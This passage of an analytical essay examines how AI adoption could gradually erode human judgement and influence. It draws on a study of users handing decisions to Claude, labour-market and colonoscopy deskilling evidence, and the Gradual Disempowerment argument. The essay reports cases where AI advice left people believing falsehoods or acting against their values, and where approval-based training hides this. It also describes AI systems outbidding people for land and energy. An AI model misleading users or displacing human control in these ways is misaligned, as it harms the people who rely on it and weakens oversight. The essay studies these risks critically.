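In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of positive ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when people seemed to have acted on Claude's advice against their own values, but stayed above average when people had come to believe something false. People who believe something false don't know it is false, so they have no reason to complain. Companies that train AI on users' immediate approval may therefore get little warning of this kind of harm.

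Among conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether people were giving up more judgement or whether different people had started leaving ratings. The rates are also approximate. Claude's ratings of this potential were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, a rater could meet that standard while often confusing moderate with severe. The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation, so they would have missed anyone who acted on Claude's advice and never mentioned it again.

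The study doesn't compare Claude with human advisers, which matters more for the question of replacement. Friends also confirm people's suspicions about their partners, and some people let a parent or a guru run their lives. Without knowing how often these things happen, we can't tell whether the people who turned to Claude kept more or less of their own judgement than they would have otherwise.

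### Getting used to it

Altman (2025), in *The Gentle Singularity*, argues that people quickly get used to remarkable technology and start expecting more. He thinks humanity is close to building superintelligence, yet finds life so far "much less weird than it seems like it should be". TechRadar quotes his view that the singularity "happens bit by bit" and that in a few decades the gradual changes will have added up to something big.

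If he is right, people could live through the arrival of human-level AI without feeling that the year was special. The tenant may have been amazed by her first conversation with a chatbot, but by the tenth she is annoyed at having to wait half a minute.

Usage data give his claim some support. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first, and have tried twice as many kinds of task. The increase in messages suggests that ChatGPT becomes a habit for many people rather than a passing novelty. The increase in kinds of task is weaker evidence, because it counts every kind a person has ever tried and so can never fall.

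However, getting used to something doesn't make it harmless. People who live near a motorway may stop noticing the noise while it still disturbs their sleep. thezvi's *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* criticises Altman for trying to convince readers that everything will be fine when, by default, it won't be. AI has felt normal so far, but this is weak evidence about how things will turn out, since it would probably have felt normal either way.

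People also adapt less well to some changes than to others. *Unemployment Alters the Set Point for Life Satisfaction* (2004), by the psychologist Richard Lucas and colleagues, used 15 years of data on more than 24,000 people in Germany. People who lost their jobs became much less satisfied with their lives, and on average they recovered only partly, even after finding new work. Those who had been unemployed before reacted just as badly the next time. So many people who lost their jobs to AI might remain less satisfied with their lives even if society as a whole adjusted easily.

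Young workers may be the first large group in this position. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) studied the records of ADP, the largest American payroll company. After generative AI became widespread, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to it, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older people in the same occupations held steady or grew.

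AI may not be the only cause. Interest rates rose over the same period, and technology companies had hired unusually many people during the pandemic. The economists found a similar pattern when they left out technology firms, which makes the pandemic hiring explanation less likely but doesn't rule out every alternative. The figures also end in mid-2025, before many of the most capable models came out.

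A gradual change could still affect young people abruptly. Suppose the insurer used to hire 20 trainee assessors a year and now hires 10. Its current staff all keep their jobs and may hardly notice the difference, but each year 10 people who would have had a career there no longer get one.

### When the human standard moves

Hiring fewer trainees also changes the standard that AI has to meet. Suppose half of the insurer's assessors are veterans who get 92% of estimates right and half are trainees who get 80% right. The average is 86%, so software that gets 88% right is better than the average assessor. If the insurer stops hiring and the trainees leave, the average rises to 92%, and the same software is now below average. When the veterans retire twenty years later, there may be no assessors left to compare the software with.

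The standard can also fall because people lose their skills. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to help doctors spot these growths. After that, the date of a patient's examination determined whether the doctor used AI. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the change.

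| Examinations | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study doesn't prove that using AI made the doctors worse. The patients before and after were different, and no centres carried on without AI for comparison. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or more rushed. Even if AI was responsible, three months seems a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of procedures. The doctors may instead have become less attentive, which they could presumably correct faster.

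Still, the figures illustrate how much a claim of parity can depend on its date. An AI system that found an adenoma in 25% of these patients on its own would have been worse than the doctors in late 2021 and better than the same doctors a few months later, without having improved. Similarly, a hospital that looked only at the period after AI arrived would see doctors doing about three percentage points better with it than without it. Compared with the earlier period, doctors using AI did about three points worse. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the same problem could arise in a larger study.

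The comparison is even harder when people work with AI. Suppose the insurer's assessors got 90% of estimates right before they had software. After some years of using it, they get 84% right without it and 92% with it. The software on its own gets 86% right.

| Human comparator | Correct estimates | Software alone (86%) |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors before the software | 90% | Worse |
| The same assessors today, without it | 84% | Better |
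| The same assessors today, with it | 92% | Worse |

The assessors' 92% in the third comparison is partly due to the software, although this comparison may look the fairest because it describes how people work now. A better version of the software would probably raise the assessors' score as well as its own, so it could match them only when they no longer added anything to its estimates. Whether they still add anything is useful to know before dismissing them, but it is a different question from whether AI does the work as well as people do.

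A survey definition can avoid the problem by comparing AI with human workers from a fixed year, as the 2019 survey of AI researchers did. Nobody can now test the workers of 2019 as they were then, so this works only if someone recorded their performance at the time. The insurer would be wise to test its assessors thoroughly before giving them the software.

It may not matter if people lose a skill they no longer need. But doctors who check the AI's work still need their skills, and a patient may depend on those skills when the system fails.

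### How small handovers could add up

Even if each of these handovers is reasonable, people might still end up with much less influence over the world than they wanted. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen without any sudden jump in AI ability or any AI seizing power.

Their argument starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, for two reasons. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company, and the systems need people to function. A café sells coffee that people like because people have money to spend, and most have money because somebody needs their work. In the US, wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%.

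If AI does the work instead, the second reason disappears and the first becomes weaker. A strike achieves nothing if the employer doesn't need the strikers. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens think. Companies that insist on human oversight lose business to companies that don't, so good intentions at one company may change little. The companies that profit can also spend money on influencing politics and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to stop the process.

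In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people are rich in absolute terms, perhaps because they own shares or receive a basic income, but they control a shrinking part of the economy. Growth statistics would look excellent. In the more severe outcome, AI companies and systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this could end in human extinction, and that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing it.

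The process could begin before AI fully replaces anyone. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete first with teams of humans and AI. If people in these teams let AI make judgements that don't reflect their own values, and the teams still win because they are faster, important work will increasingly reflect values that nobody chose. By their figures, people rarely let AI make such judgements in conversations today, but those conversations are between individuals and a chatbot, and individuals face less pressure to keep up with rivals than companies do.

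One objection is that people don't need to work to have influence. Pensioners do no paid work, and politicians listen to them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in states that still depend on workers, and that nobody has seen how a state behaves when it needs hardly anyone's labour. They would be right, but the lack of examples also means we have little evidence that democratic institutions would fail.

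A more hopeful reply is that AI can give people influence they never had. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer can now write a letter that her landlord takes seriously. If everyone had a capable AI that acted in their interests, it could warn them that they were losing control and help them organise. Much of this depends on whether the AI acts in their interests, and on whether the people they are dealing with, such as the landlord, have a more capable one. Kulveit and colleagues also stress that making each AI obey its user would not be enough, because the pressure to replace people comes from competition between users. A manager who would prefer to keep her human claims assessors may still have her obedient AI dismiss them because her competitors have dismissed theirs.

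The process might also be interrupted. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Societies often resist changes that hurt them, and local opposition has already stopped some American data centres. Young people who can't find work are more likely to demand action than people whose jobs are changing slowly, so the abrupt change that hurts them could also get the transition noticed. Kulveit and colleagues expect such resistance to become harder as economic power shifts. This is plausible, but they don't show that power would shift before voters reacted.

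The argument is therefore stronger as an explanation of how people could gradually lose influence than as evidence that they will. It also gives a reason to watch whether people can still take back the judgements they hand over. The tenant can go back to asking her sister whenever she likes. The insurer can go back to its assessors while they still work there and remember how to estimate damage. Once they have retired and nobody has trained replacements, rebuilding the department would take years, during which competitors would be settling claims more cheaply. The insurer might then be unable to afford to use human judgement again, even though no law would forbid it.
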